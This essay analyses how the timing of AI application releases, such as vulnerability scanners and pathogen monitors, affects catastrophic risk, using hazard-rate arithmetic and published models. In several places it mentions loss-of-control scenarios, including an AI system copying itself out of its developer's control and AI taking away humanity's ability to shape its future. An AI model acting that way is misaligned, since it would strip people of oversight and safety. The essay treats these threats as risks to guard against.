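# When to release beneficial AI tools: how timing affects near-term catastrophic risk

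## What is being timed, and what "acute risk" means

Suppose a company has trained an AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The people who maintain operating systems, browsers and hospital networks could use it to find and repair their own mistakes, but criminals and hostile governments could use it to find the same mistakes and break in. The company can sell access to everyone on the same day, give the maintainers access some months before anyone else, or keep the model in-house until better safeguards exist. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this kind of choice in 2026 with Project Glasswing.

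The general form of this choice is when to release an AI application. An application, or tool, is a product or system built on an AI model for a particular use, such as a code scanner, a forecasting assistant, a companion chatbot, or a monitor for new pathogens. The model itself is separate and can support many applications. Some applications could make a catastrophe less likely while AI is advancing quickly, many offer no particular protection, and a few add danger. The flaw-finder is dual-use, meaning that it serves both protection and attack. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls AI as a whole dual-use and judges that existing models are already capable enough to be useful to attackers. The question for any application is whether releasing it earlier or later changes how dangerous the coming years are, or how many dangerous years there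 will be.

### The acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time when the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is unusually high and nobody has yet reduced it. The definition does not specify when the period begins, and no single event has to mark its end. The period's hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. Its exit rate is the chance per year that the period ends safely.

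A tool can affect either rate. Giving software maintainers a tool that finds flaws would mostly lower the hazard rate by leaving attackers fewer ways in. Other tools would mostly raise the exit rate. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes systems that verify treaties. Governments that would all accept an agreement sometimes fail to reach one because they cannot trust each other to keep it, and better monitoring could remove that obstacle. A tool's protective value is how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe or shortens the acute risk period once it is in use. The acceleration cost, which counts against this value, is the added risk from a release that brings more dangerous AI closer and leaves less time to prepare.

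The idea predates the phrase. In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, Dewey (2015) considered a future in which every AI project carries some risk of a jump in capability too fast for anyone to react to. He reasoned that humanity's chances of survival would then decay exponentially until someone ended "the risk period". For example, if the hazard were a constant 2 percent a year, the chance of surviving ten years would be about 82 percent, and twenty years about 67 percent. Dewey found four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the period: international coordination, an autonomous "sovereign" AI, a human project empowered by AI, or some other decisive technological advantage.

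The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, used the full phrase "acute risk period" in a December 2017 appeal for donations. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would need a stable period to work out what such a future looks like. Before that, someone would have to end the acute risk period, because people who make irreversible decisions under severe time pressure are likely to make them disastrously. Ending it would take a risk-mitigating technology, and MIRI thought the most likely source was an AI system built to do a small set of science and engineering tasks. A follow-up note, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that this was the sequence of events the institute would be least surprised to see if things went well, not its own plan of work.

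*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two researchers at the same institute, instead argues for an internationally enforced halt to work on frontier models, the most capable of the day, until the field has good reason to be confident that it can resume safely.

All of these are very large interventions. An ordinary application like a code scanner can be expected, at most, to slightly reduce the hazard rate for some years or to make a larger step, such as an agreement, somewhat more likely. This is a smaller claim than MIRI's, so less has to be true for it to hold.

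A related term, the "time of perils", is broader. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined planetary civilisations that discover science and gain the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some set limits and survive the time of perils, while others perish. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, trace the claim that humanity is now in such a time to the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord as well as to Sagan. In that version, the dangers include nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change as well as AI, and the period happens once in history, with civilisation either securing stability or ending. Philosophers dispute whether the risk would stay low afterwards. Much of the case for timing tools well does not depend on the answer, because a lower chance of catastrophe over the next ten years is worth having whatever happens in the following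 centuries.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also separate state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from each year the world spends in a vulnerable condition, as when hospitals run software with unpatched holes. Transition risk comes from the step that ends the condition, such as handing important decisions to far more capable AI systems. Getting through the period faster reduces state risk because there are fewer vulnerable years. It does not by itself reduce transition risk, and may increase it if people reach the step less prepared.

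### Which catastrophes

Someone could use AI to design or produce a pathogen that causes a pandemic. Attackers could use it to shut down power, hospitals or payments across whole countries. AI systems could pursue goals that nobody intended and take away humanity's ability to influence its own future. Barnett and Scher call this loss of control and regard it as the default outcome if superintelligence comes soon. AI could also help start a war between great powers, or help a small group seize and hold a state.

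These dangers differ in severity as well as in kind. Much of the literature on risk periods concerns existential catastrophe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner define as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. A cyberattack that cut off electricity for a month would be far less severe, but still a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. An argument about timing that holds for one of these dangers may not hold for another.

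Most tools also affect one danger far more than the others. A pathogen monitor, for example, does little to reduce the risk of war. But some indirect effects matter too. Forethought points out that much stronger information security could limit the spread of powerful models and make it harder for an AI system to copy itself out of its developer's control, so a flaw-finder might also help protect against loss of control.

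### Four dates

When people talk about a tool "arriving", they often conflate four different dates. The capability exists once any model can find serious flaws when prompted well. The application comes later, when someone builds, for example, a scanner that searches a whole codebase, checks which suspected flaws are real and drafts repairs. Release is when the tool becomes available to some group, which may be the developer's own staff, a few dozen trusted maintainers, paying customers, or anyone able to download a file. The choice of group matters as much as the date. Adoption is when people come to rely on the tool, so that maintainers run it routinely and the users of their software install the repairs.

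Different people control the gaps between these dates. Forethought suggests preparing specialised data and supporting software in advance, so that an application can appear as soon as the underlying models are good enough. To speed adoption, it recommends better interfaces, a brand that users trust, and institutions that are ready to take up the tool. A company that holds back a finished scanner lengthens only the gap between building and release. This doesn't move the capability date, and a competitor may reach the same capability in the meantime.

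A beneficial AI tool lowers risk only when people adopt it. A vulnerability scanner protects a hospital only after someone runs it, someone writes a patch for the flaw it finds, and the hospital installs the patch. Moulange makes this argument about biological defence in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, where he writes, "The tool isn't the defence." He describes researchers who publish papers promising to speed up vaccine development and post their software online. He asks whether anyone checked that vaccine developers need the software, whether it beats what they already use, whether anyone told them about it, and whether they can get it running in less than a month.

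Public release doesn't ensure that the people who could benefit from a tool will use it either. Moulange says academics he knows went without "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for months after paying subscribers had them. This evidence is anecdotal, and he would like to see randomised trials of how much AI tools help expert defenders.

Adoption can also come before public release. If a developer's staff use an AI system to automate safety research, the system may provide most of its protection before any outsider sees it.

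Risk, by contrast, can rise on any of the earlier dates. Once the capability exists, thieves may steal the model, or it may act in ways its developer fails to control, even if it has no customers. The developer may also use the model to build its successor, and that research can happen entirely inside the company. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which makes recommendations to frontier developers, came out of a two-day workshop on risks from AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. The workshop's 20 participants generally agreed on how such risks may emerge.

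A working application can attract money and imitators. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) treats this as a real way a tool might speed up the arrival of more powerful AI, but expects the effect to be very small for tools far from core AI research, such as automated negotiation.

Attackers can start benefiting from a tool as soon as it is released if they have access or can get it. They may also need much less time than defenders to benefit, because an intruder needs only one open flaw, while maintainers have to find the flaw, repair it and install the repair on every machine that matters. This is why there is interest in giving defenders a head start, a period when they have a capability and attackers don't yet have its equal. A head start helps very little if it ends before defenders have adopted the tool.

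### From differential technological development to def/acc

The standard source for the idea that the order of inventions matters is Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, the world probably cannot stop its development, and that for the worst technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people do have some influence over how fast each technology develops and the order in which technologies come into use. Bostrom proposed using that influence to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies, a strategy he called differential technological development.

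Bostrom's main example was nanotechnology, where he wanted defence systems deployed before offensive capabilities became available to many independent powers. He argued that the order is hard to correct afterwards because once many actors share a technology, preventing its further spread becomes extremely difficult. For biotechnology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as much as possible. He counted advances that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, except where a responsible country makes them and widens its lead over potential enemies.

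Bostrom compared the date when a defence is deployed, which is close to adoption, with the date when others can get the offensive capability. The ordering effect is the gain from having a protective capability before the threat it protects against, rather than after. On his terms, a defence that exists only in a laboratory when the threat spreads has not secured that gain.

Defensive acceleration, or def/acc, is a related idea that is later and more activist. Barnett and Scher describe it as a social movement to speed up defensive technologies, and cite Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who discussed the approach in 2023. They are sceptical because some technologies, such as those used in biological weapons, look much easier to weaponize than to defend against.

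People use the term loosely. Moulange quotes Matt Clifford, an advocate of def/acc in Britain, who uses it very broadly to mean building infrastructure for a future "where our values win". Moulange's version has three steps: choose the areas that matter most and find technologies within them that favour defence; develop those technologies earlier, faster or further than the others; and plan ahead for getting them to defenders. He thinks people most often skip the last step. Bostrom's original formulation also left that step almost entirely open.

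In 2025 Forethought narrowed the idea to AI under the name "differential AI development". This covers slowing down risky AI developments, favouring approaches to building AI that seem safer from the outset, and speeding up beneficial applications, which Forethought calls "differential application development". Forethought focuses mostly on applications because one group can speed up a useful tool on its own, whereas slowing something down usually fails unless many others agree, since a competitor can build it instead. Forethought finds it hard to imagine speeding up an important application by decades, because the market would produce it sooner anyway, but expects that gains of months, and perhaps years in neglected areas, are possible. While AI is improving quickly, a few months may be enough to change whether a protective capability appears before the matching threat.

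There are four main positions on timing. The first is that companies should delay applications that offer little protection, because releasing them brings more dangerous AI closer without improving safety. The second is that funders, developers and governments should speed up protective tools, so that people are using them before the threats they address arrive. The third is that the public should get new systems while they are still fairly weak, so that society can find the problems and adapt. The fourth is that defenders should get a tool first, with wider access once the most important repairs are in place. Someone could consistently hold the first two positions, and want to delay a companion chatbot and speed up a pathogen monitor. But the company with the flaw-finder has to choose between the last two, because it cannot open the same model to everyone and reserve it for the maintainers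 at the same time.

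## How a release date changes total risk: the arithmetic

We can calculate the total chance of catastrophe over the acute risk period from the hazard rate, h, and the exit rate, e, alone. Nobody knows the true values of these rates, so the figures in the calculations are illustrative, and only the relations between them matter.

### Danger and length

Suppose both rates stay constant. In any year the period can end in catastrophe, with chance h, or end safely, with chance e. The chance that it eventually ends in catastrophe is then h's share of the two:

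total risk = h / (h + e)

If h is 1 percent a year and e is 9 percent a year, total risk is 10 percent. The period lasts 1/(h + e) years on average, which is ten years here, so multiplying the yearly danger, h, by the average length also gives 10 percent.

If a new tool permanently raised the exit rate to 10 percent, the period would last about 9.1 years on average and total risk would fall to 9.1 percent. If a tool halved the hazard rate instead, total risk would fall to 5.3 percent. The second tool reduces risk more because it makes a much larger change. The odds of catastrophe are h to e, or one to nine without either tool, so doubling the exit rate would reduce total risk exactly as much as halving the hazard rate. A funder choosing between a code scanner and a treaty-verification system should ask which of the two rates they can change by the larger proportion.

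Haste can also make the step that ends a dangerous period more likely to go wrong. Suppose the period carries a background risk of catastrophe (state risk) of 1 percent a year, people attempt the step at a rate of 9 percent a year, and 5 percent of attempts cause a catastrophe (transition risk). Total risk is then 14.5 percent. Raising the rate of attempts to 10 percent a year lowers total risk to 13.6 percent, but if the hurry also raises the transition risk to 6 percent, total risk returns to about 14.5 percent.

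Real hazard rates also change over time, so the yearly or monthly hazards have to be added up. A cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − exp(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year, which adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

Gan, an economist, studies rules for slowing down a frontier developer. His main scenario uses a forecasting group's judgment that humanity has a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control during an 18-month "takeoff". The group is the AI Futures Project, and the takeoff runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same 75 percent and places three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months.

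If that were right, a tool's usefulness would depend heavily on when people used it. A tool that cut the hazard by a tenth during the first 15 months would lower total risk from 75 to about 74.1 percent. If people used it only in the last three months, total risk would fall to about 72.3 percent, which is three times the reduction in a fifth of the time. Early release would still be useful because adoption is slow. A hospital that starts installing a scanner in month 12 may have it running by month 15.

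### What one tool is worth

Most early releases don't change either rate permanently, because somebody else would have built a similar tool before long. The gain lasts only for the time by which the release is early. If a tool arrives D years sooner and cuts the hazard rate by a share f while people use it, the gain is roughly

h × f × D

If the hazard is 1 percent a year and a tool cuts it by 10 percent, releasing the tool one year early lowers total risk by about 0.1 percentage points. The exact reduction is nearer 0.09 points, because a world that escapes catastrophe this year still faces risk in later years. A tool that raises the exit rate can reduce risk by about as much. Raising that rate by one percentage point for one year adds a 1 percent chance of avoiding the 10 percent risk still ahead, which also lowers total risk by 0.1 points.

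Releasing a tool early can increase risk by leaving less time to prepare for more dangerous AI. If the release brings that AI closer by d years, and each year of preparation would have lowered the risk by m percentage points, the release adds m × d percentage points of risk. People sometimes confuse d with D, the number of years by which the tool itself arrives early. A scanner could reach hospitals a year early and bring the next generation of models forward by only a day.

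If a year of preparation is worth one percentage point, the tool above breaks even when d is 0.1 years, or about five weeks. It lowers total risk if it speeds up dangerous AI by less than that, and raises it otherwise. The break-even point moves a lot with the inputs:

| Illustrative case | Hazard per year (h) | Share cut (f) | Years early (D) | Value of a year's preparation (m) | Break-even acceleration (d) |
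|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 10% | 1 | 1 point | about 5 weeks |
| Weaker tool | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1 point | about 4 days |
| Tool only six months early | 1% | 10% | 0.5 | 1 point | about 18 days |
| More valuable preparation | 1% | 10% | 1 | 5 points | about 1 week |
| Strong tool in a dangerous year | 4% | 25% | 1 | 1 point | 1 year |
| Tool with no protective value | 1% | 0% | 1 | 1 point | 0 |

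In the last case, early release raises total risk if it speeds up dangerous AI at all. A companion chatbot might be an example. The calculation leaves out the benefits to its users, which may be large, and anything society might learn about AI's harms from its use. For a dual-use tool, f is the net reduction in the hazard. If open release of a flaw-finding tool cut the hazard by 10 percent through repairs and raised it by 12 percent through new attacks, f would be negative, and releasing the tool sooner would increase the risk even if it didn't speed up dangerous AI.

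I would trust the method more than any single value of m, because published guesses differ enormously. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 50 percent if someone had built superintelligence that year, and supposes that it would take about 50 years to solve the alignment problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On those estimates, which the paper stresses are very uncertain, a year of work would lower the risk by about one percentage point. In the scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, by contrast, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by about 0.36. If that year came before the takeoff and carried no danger of its own, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 36 points, from 75 to 39 percent.

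The hazard and the value of preparation need to come from the same assumptions about the future. In a world with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, cutting the hazard by a tenth throughout the takeoff lowers the total risk by about 3.7 points, which is more than the benefit in the first row of the table. The break-even acceleration is therefore about five weeks again, though the exact match is partly luck. Putting 36 points into the first row without also raising the tool's benefit would wrongly imply that a one-day acceleration cancels that benefit. Someone who assumes AI is very dangerous when counting the harm from acceleration, but only slightly dangerous when counting the protection, will reject almost every tool.

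Gan's main point is that the value of preparation is unknown, because nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. In his scenario, a policy of learning first and then repeating the full-speed path leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, even at the lowest research productivity for which the policy stays within its promised limits on risk and delay. If research is less productive than that, keeping monthly risk under the same cap requires a longer delay.

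### Arriving before the threat

The gain per month can be much larger when a tool answers one specific threat. Suppose AI makes a new kind of attack possible, the attack carries a 4 percent yearly chance of catastrophe while nothing stops it, and the defence comes into use six months later. The gap leaves about a 2 percent risk. Bringing the defence forward by three months halves that risk, and bringing it forward by six removes it. Speeding it up further adds nothing against this threat, since there is no longer a gap to close. This is the ordering effect in its simplest form:

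risk from the gap = hazard while undefended × (date of defence − date of threat), or zero if the defence comes first

The date of defence here is the date of adoption.

The first three months of speed-up cut total risk by one percentage point. That is ten times the reduction in the table's starting case, although the speed-up is only a quarter as long. The formula is the same, but the hazard is four times as high and the defence removes all of it instead of a tenth.

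In practice nobody knows when the threat will arrive, which makes the cut-off gradual. Suppose the attack is equally likely to become possible at any point in the next 24 months, and the defence is due at month 12. The expected gap is three months and the expected risk is 1 percent. Moving the defence to month 9 cuts the risk by about 0.44 percentage points, moving it to month 6 cuts another 0.31, and moving it to month 3 cuts another 0.19. Having it ready immediately cuts only the last 0.06. Each further month of speed-up reduces the risk by less, though it always helps somewhat. This is an argument for funders to start early on many defences rather than spend heavily to bring one forward by the last few weeks.

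The calculation also has to include any effect on the threat's date. If work that brings the defence forward by three months also brings the attack forward by three months, for instance by publishing a method that attackers can copy, the gap stays at six months. A tool that finds software flaws is an extreme case because the same model can be both the defence and the threat. If everyone gets it on the same day, the gap is the time maintainers need to find and repair the flaws attackers are already looking for.

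### Releasing something that is itself dangerous

The calculations so far assume the release is safe apart from its effect on the pace of AI. Binder's 2021 model of superintelligence instead considers a technology that might cause a catastrophe when deployed but would end other dangers if it worked. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes this model as minimalist.

Each year of waiting exposes the world to a background hazard h. If someone deploys the system after t years, there is a chance p that it goes wrong, and p falls as safety work continues. The overall chance of success is the chance of surviving until deployment multiplied by the chance that deployment goes well:

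exp(−h × t) × (1 − p)

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor at the proportional rate h, the background hazard, and raises the second. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the second factor grows proportionally faster than h. The best time to deploy is when the two rates are equal.

Now let the risk of deployment fall at a constant proportional rate k. A short wait then raises the chance of success by k × p / (1 − p) in proportion. Setting this equal to h gives the highest deployment risk worth accepting:

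p = h / (h + k)

If background risk is 0.1 percent a year and deployment risk falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold for release is a deployment risk of about 1 percent. A deployment risk that starts at 20 percent takes about 30 years to fall that far. Waiting that long adds roughly 3 percentage points of background risk, so total risk is about 4 percent, compared with 20 percent for deploying immediately.

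The answer depends heavily on h. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that nuclear war has about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. If that were the only background danger, the yearly hazard would be about 0.001 percent and the threshold about 0.01 percent. The paper describes other new technologies, such as synthetic biology, as a much larger danger and therefore the strongest reason for hurrying.

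An actor that cares mainly about its own survival will use a higher h. A government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would accept a deployment risk of about 9 percent, while humanity as a whole should accept only 1 percent. This gap produces the model's risk-compensation result. Suppose a new safety technique cuts the risk of deployment from 12 percent to 6 percent. The government would have waited at 12 percent but goes ahead at 6 percent, although humanity would do better to wait.

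I think this result needs another assumption. Without the technique, the same government would have waited just under three years, until the risk had fallen to 9 percent, and then deployed, which is worse than deploying at 6 percent. The technique therefore makes things worse only if those three years would have changed who decides or how, for example by letting states reach an agreement or a more cautious developer get there first. That could well happen, but the algebra doesn't include it. A tool that makes a risky system look acceptable can lead someone to use that system sooner, and estimates of the tool's protection should subtract this effect.

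A protective tool can also give the government reason to wait longer before deployment, because it makes waiting safer. If the tool halves the danger the government perceives from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the highest deployment risk the government should accept falls from about 9 percent to about 5 percent.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's 2026 paper applies the same trade-off to a different background danger, death from any cause, including old age. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of people alive now and leaves aside future generations. He assumes that these people have an average of 40 years left to live, which implies a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would lower the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to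 launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent. He compares launching to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

With the option to wait, the sums are less extreme. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for various starting risks and rates of safety progress, among them these:

| Yearly cut in launch risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
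|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

The best wait is short when safety work achieves almost nothing, because waiting barely lowers the risk, and also when safety work is very fast, because it is soon done. The wait is longest when safety work proceeds at an intermediate pace and the starting risk is high. With a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people discount future years at 3 percent, but with the same discounting it falls to 6.7 years if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good.

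These waits end while the risk is still at a level many people would find appalling. With 10 percent yearly progress, Bostrom's formula gives a threshold of about 19 percent, whereas the simple deployment model gave 1 percent at almost the same rate of progress. Nearly all the difference comes from replacing a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction with a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying. A reader who gives weight to future generations has reason to reject the higher threshold, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing and ordinary deaths would not. Bostrom notes that from an impersonal point of view, even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support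 any particular policy.

The part of the paper most relevant to applications drops the assumption of steady safety progress. Bostrom divides the wait into the time before AGI exists (roughly, AI with general abilities at or above the human level) and a deliberate pause between having it and deploying it widely. He expects a burst of progress at the start of the pause, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the rate jumps to 70 percent a year for about four months, falls to 25 percent for a year, and then slows further. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If the decision-maker could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan, which Bostrom describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to have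 it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years.

The value of preparation, m, therefore depends on which months a release uses up. If the launch risk is 20 percent, a year of progress at 5 percent removes one point, while progress at a yearly rate of 70 percent removes about six points in under four months. Losing a month from the late pause therefore adds about twenty times as much risk as losing a month now. A product that brings the whole schedule forward may use up only months of slow progress, if the later pause stays as long. If its revenue or published methods also help competitors catch up, it may shorten the lead that would have made the pause possible, and the lost months are then those of fast progress. Bostrom judges that any current lead is only a few months.

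The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. In the same scenario, if death rates fell at the start of the pause to the level he expects from a successful superintelligence, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. He says specialised AI applications, especially in medicine, could in principle cause such a fall. If near-AGI systems instead doubled the death rate, for example by spreading the ability to make bioweapons, the best pause for a decision-maker facing a 20 percent starting risk would shrink from 9.4 months to 3.6 months. Protective applications therefore reduce danger directly and also give people more time for a safer transition.

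Bostrom also argues that when nobody knows how risky a system is, letting test results decide when to launch is better than fixing a date in advance. This applies to ordinary products too. In one of his scenarios, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent and delays launch by about a year and a half. He adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

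Bostrom's numbers shouldn't be used for a code scanner, though. A successful superintelligence would remove most of the background danger in one step, and in his model it would nearly abolish death from ageing. The scanner removes a small share of one danger. Waiting a month for it adds about 0.008 percentage points to total risk in the starting case above, while waiting a month for superintelligence adds about 0.2 points to each living person's risk. The scanner's developer can also release it in stages and withdraw a hosted version if something goes wrong, while Bostrom's model has a single irreversible launch. The models of superintelligence also have no term for the possibility that releasing one product speeds up a different and more dangerous one, which is the main downside of releasing most applications.

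The marginal rule still applies. A developer should keep preparing as long as another month of preparation removes more risk than a month without the tool adds. If a tool has real protective value and is already safe to release, further preparation soon stops being worth the delay.

### Speeding up everything and speeding up one thing

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological progress in general makes long-run survival more or less likely. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the current level of technology. The world has to pass through every level once, so the risk from each level is its hazard multiplied by the time spent there. Going through a dangerous stretch twice as fast halves the risk from that stretch, even if the hazard rises sooner.

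Stopping technological progress is the worst choice in this model, because catastrophe is eventually certain if technology stays at any level with a positive hazard. One example is a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly hazard might well be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks kept recurring, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

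The result doesn't hold for transition risk, because doing each risky experiment sooner doesn't change its chance of disaster. Gan points out that slowing down doesn't lower this risk either, unless people use the extra months for safety research.

In the latest version of their paper (December 2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that progress can lower risk by speeding up technical solutions and by making societies rich enough to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

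The basic result does not justify releasing things in general, because it holds only for a perfectly balanced acceleration, one that brings forward every influence on the hazard rate together. In the paper's counterexample, the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a second factor for policies and protective tools, which improves on a fixed schedule. If technology grows slowly enough, the cumulative hazard is finite. On one such growth path it adds up to 2, which leaves about a 14 percent chance of survival. If technology grows faster while protection keeps to its old schedule, the cumulative hazard becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

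Releasing a single application is almost never a balanced acceleration. A companion chatbot that brings in money for larger models mostly speeds up the first factor, while a pathogen monitor mostly speeds up the second. The growth model therefore doesn't support accelerating the chatbot, and its counterexample is close to an argument for treating the two applications differently.

### If the dangerous period never ends

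All of these sums assume that safety is reachable, which the philosopher David Thorstad doubts. The claim that humanity is in a temporary time of perils needs some reason to expect risk to fall later and stay low, and he thinks its supporters have mostly just asserted that it will. *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a condensed version of his paper, reports that he considers an earlier model by Aschenbrenner the best argument for the claim. In that model, risk follows a Kuznets curve, rising as societies grow and then falling once they are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of existential risk. The most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, and if so, growing richer gives no strong reason to expect them to fall.

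Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model meets the objection. In it, technology raises the hazard directly, and policy can lower the hazard at some cost to consumption. Risk can still rise and then fall, because richer people lose less by giving up some consumption and have more to protect. I find this a fair answer to the objection as stated, but it relies on a planner who sees the danger and chooses the best policy. Governments that underestimate a risk, or that fear falling behind a rival, may not behave that way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that extreme enough policy failures can reverse their result.

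In the two-rate formula, if the hazard stays at 1 percent a year and the exit rate falls from 9 percent to 0.1 percent, total risk rises from 10 percent to about 91 percent. If the exit rate is zero, total risk is 100 percent. Halving the hazard would then leave total risk unchanged and only move the average date of the catastrophe from 100 years away to 200.

A low exit rate also changes which tools are most valuable. At an exit rate of 0.1 percent, cutting the hazard by a tenth for one year lowers total risk by less than 0.01 percentage points, because a world that survives this year will probably suffer a catastrophe later. Raising the exit rate by one point for one year lowers total risk by about 0.9 points. Someone who cares mainly about the very long run and shares Thorstad's pessimism should therefore prefer tools that might help end the period, such as treaty verification, if they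 have any chance of working.

Ordinary protective tools keep their value over a shorter horizon, even with no exit from the period of risk. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years is about 9.5 percent. Halving the hazard for those ten years lowers that chance to about 4.9 percent.

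## The case for delaying products that protect little

A product that protects nobody raises total risk if it brings dangerous AI even slightly closer. Its users still gain something from it. The case for delay is that most of them would lose little by waiting.

### Postponed benefits and permanent losses

Suppose a company could release a video generator now or wait until the acute risk period is over. If it waits and the period ends safely, people lose the years of use in between, and those who die in the meantime never get to use it, but others still get the generator later, probably in a better version. If releasing it now contributes to a catastrophe that kills everyone, nobody gets those later benefits or any others. A product with little protective value should therefore wait if releasing it adds any risk by speeding up AI development or makes dangerous misuse easier.

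How much added risk justifies a delay depends on what the product is worth and how much of the future is at stake. Suppose the product makes life better by a share s, averaged over everyone, and the delay lasts D years. The delay costs each person the equivalent of s × D years of life. If releasing the product adds a probability r of a catastrophe that would cost T years, the expected cost of release is r × T. Delay is better when

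r > s × D / T

If the video generator makes life 0.1 percent better, each person loses the equivalent of about 3.7 days of life from a ten-year delay. People alive today have roughly 40 years left on average, so counting only their interests, delay is better if release adds more than a 1 in 4,000 chance of extinction. If a year of preparation lowers total risk by one percentage point, release would add that much risk by bringing dangerous AI about nine days closer. One video generator may well have a smaller effect than that.

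The threshold is far lower for someone who also counts future generations. If humanity would otherwise last a million years at its present size, the same product would only have to bring dangerous AI forward by about half a minute to justify delay. The case for delay is therefore very strong on this view, as long as the product does speed up dangerous AI. If only people alive now count, the speed-up must be much larger.

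The case for delay also depends on the dangerous period ending. If the exit rate is close to zero, holding a product back until the period ends means holding it back indefinitely, and people lose its benefits altogether. The delay must also keep the product off the market, which it won't do if a rival launches the same thing a month later.

### What else the resources could do

A product can also leave the world less safe without speeding up frontier AI development or helping attackers, because it uses resources that could have gone to protection. For example, engineers tuning a companion chatbot's voice could be building a pathogen monitor instead, and chips rendering videos could be used to search hospital software for flaws.

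United Nations University's *The Great AI Release*, an essay on the public launch of generative AI, argues that research on disease, climate and energy shouldn't have to compete for resources with products meant mainly for convenience or entertainment. This choice may become more important because, according to Forethought, decisions about where to use computing power will increasingly determine which applications improve fastest as AI systems do more of the research.

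The weak step is the assumption that the freed resources would go to safety research. A company that cancels a video generator may use the chips to train its next frontier model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI broke a commitment to give its superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured. That team worked on making very capable AI systems act as intended, and OpenAI disbanded it in 2024. An explicit promise may not be enough to get computing power to safety researchers, so there is little reason to expect them to get it without one.

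If an hour of frontier training adds as much risk as an hour of protective work removes, cancelling the video generator reduces risk only when more than half of the freed computing time goes to protection. With a smaller share, cancelling it increases risk. The opportunity-cost argument is therefore most useful to someone who controls both uses of the computing time, such as a government deciding who gets time on a public computing cluster. It is a weaker reason to ask a company to withhold a product and trust it to spend the freed time on protection.

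### Who argues for something like this

The closest published arguments differ from this one in what they would delay, and why.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* in 2025 that if he had had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that." AlphaFold, which DeepMind built, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence. The journalist Cleo Abram read the remark back to him in a 2026 interview for her series Huge Conversations.

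Hassabis described an ideal world in which the best scientists built artificial general intelligence together, in a collaboration like the particle physics laboratory CERN, making sure they understood each step even if this took one or two decades longer. Meanwhile, developers would have produced many narrow systems like AlphaFold, so that people would not have had to wait for new medicines, materials and energy sources. The joint project would have slowed the frontier itself. His preference for narrow systems is closer to the argument for delaying products, but he favors them for their scientific and medical benefits, not their protective value. He thinks competition has since made this path unavailable.

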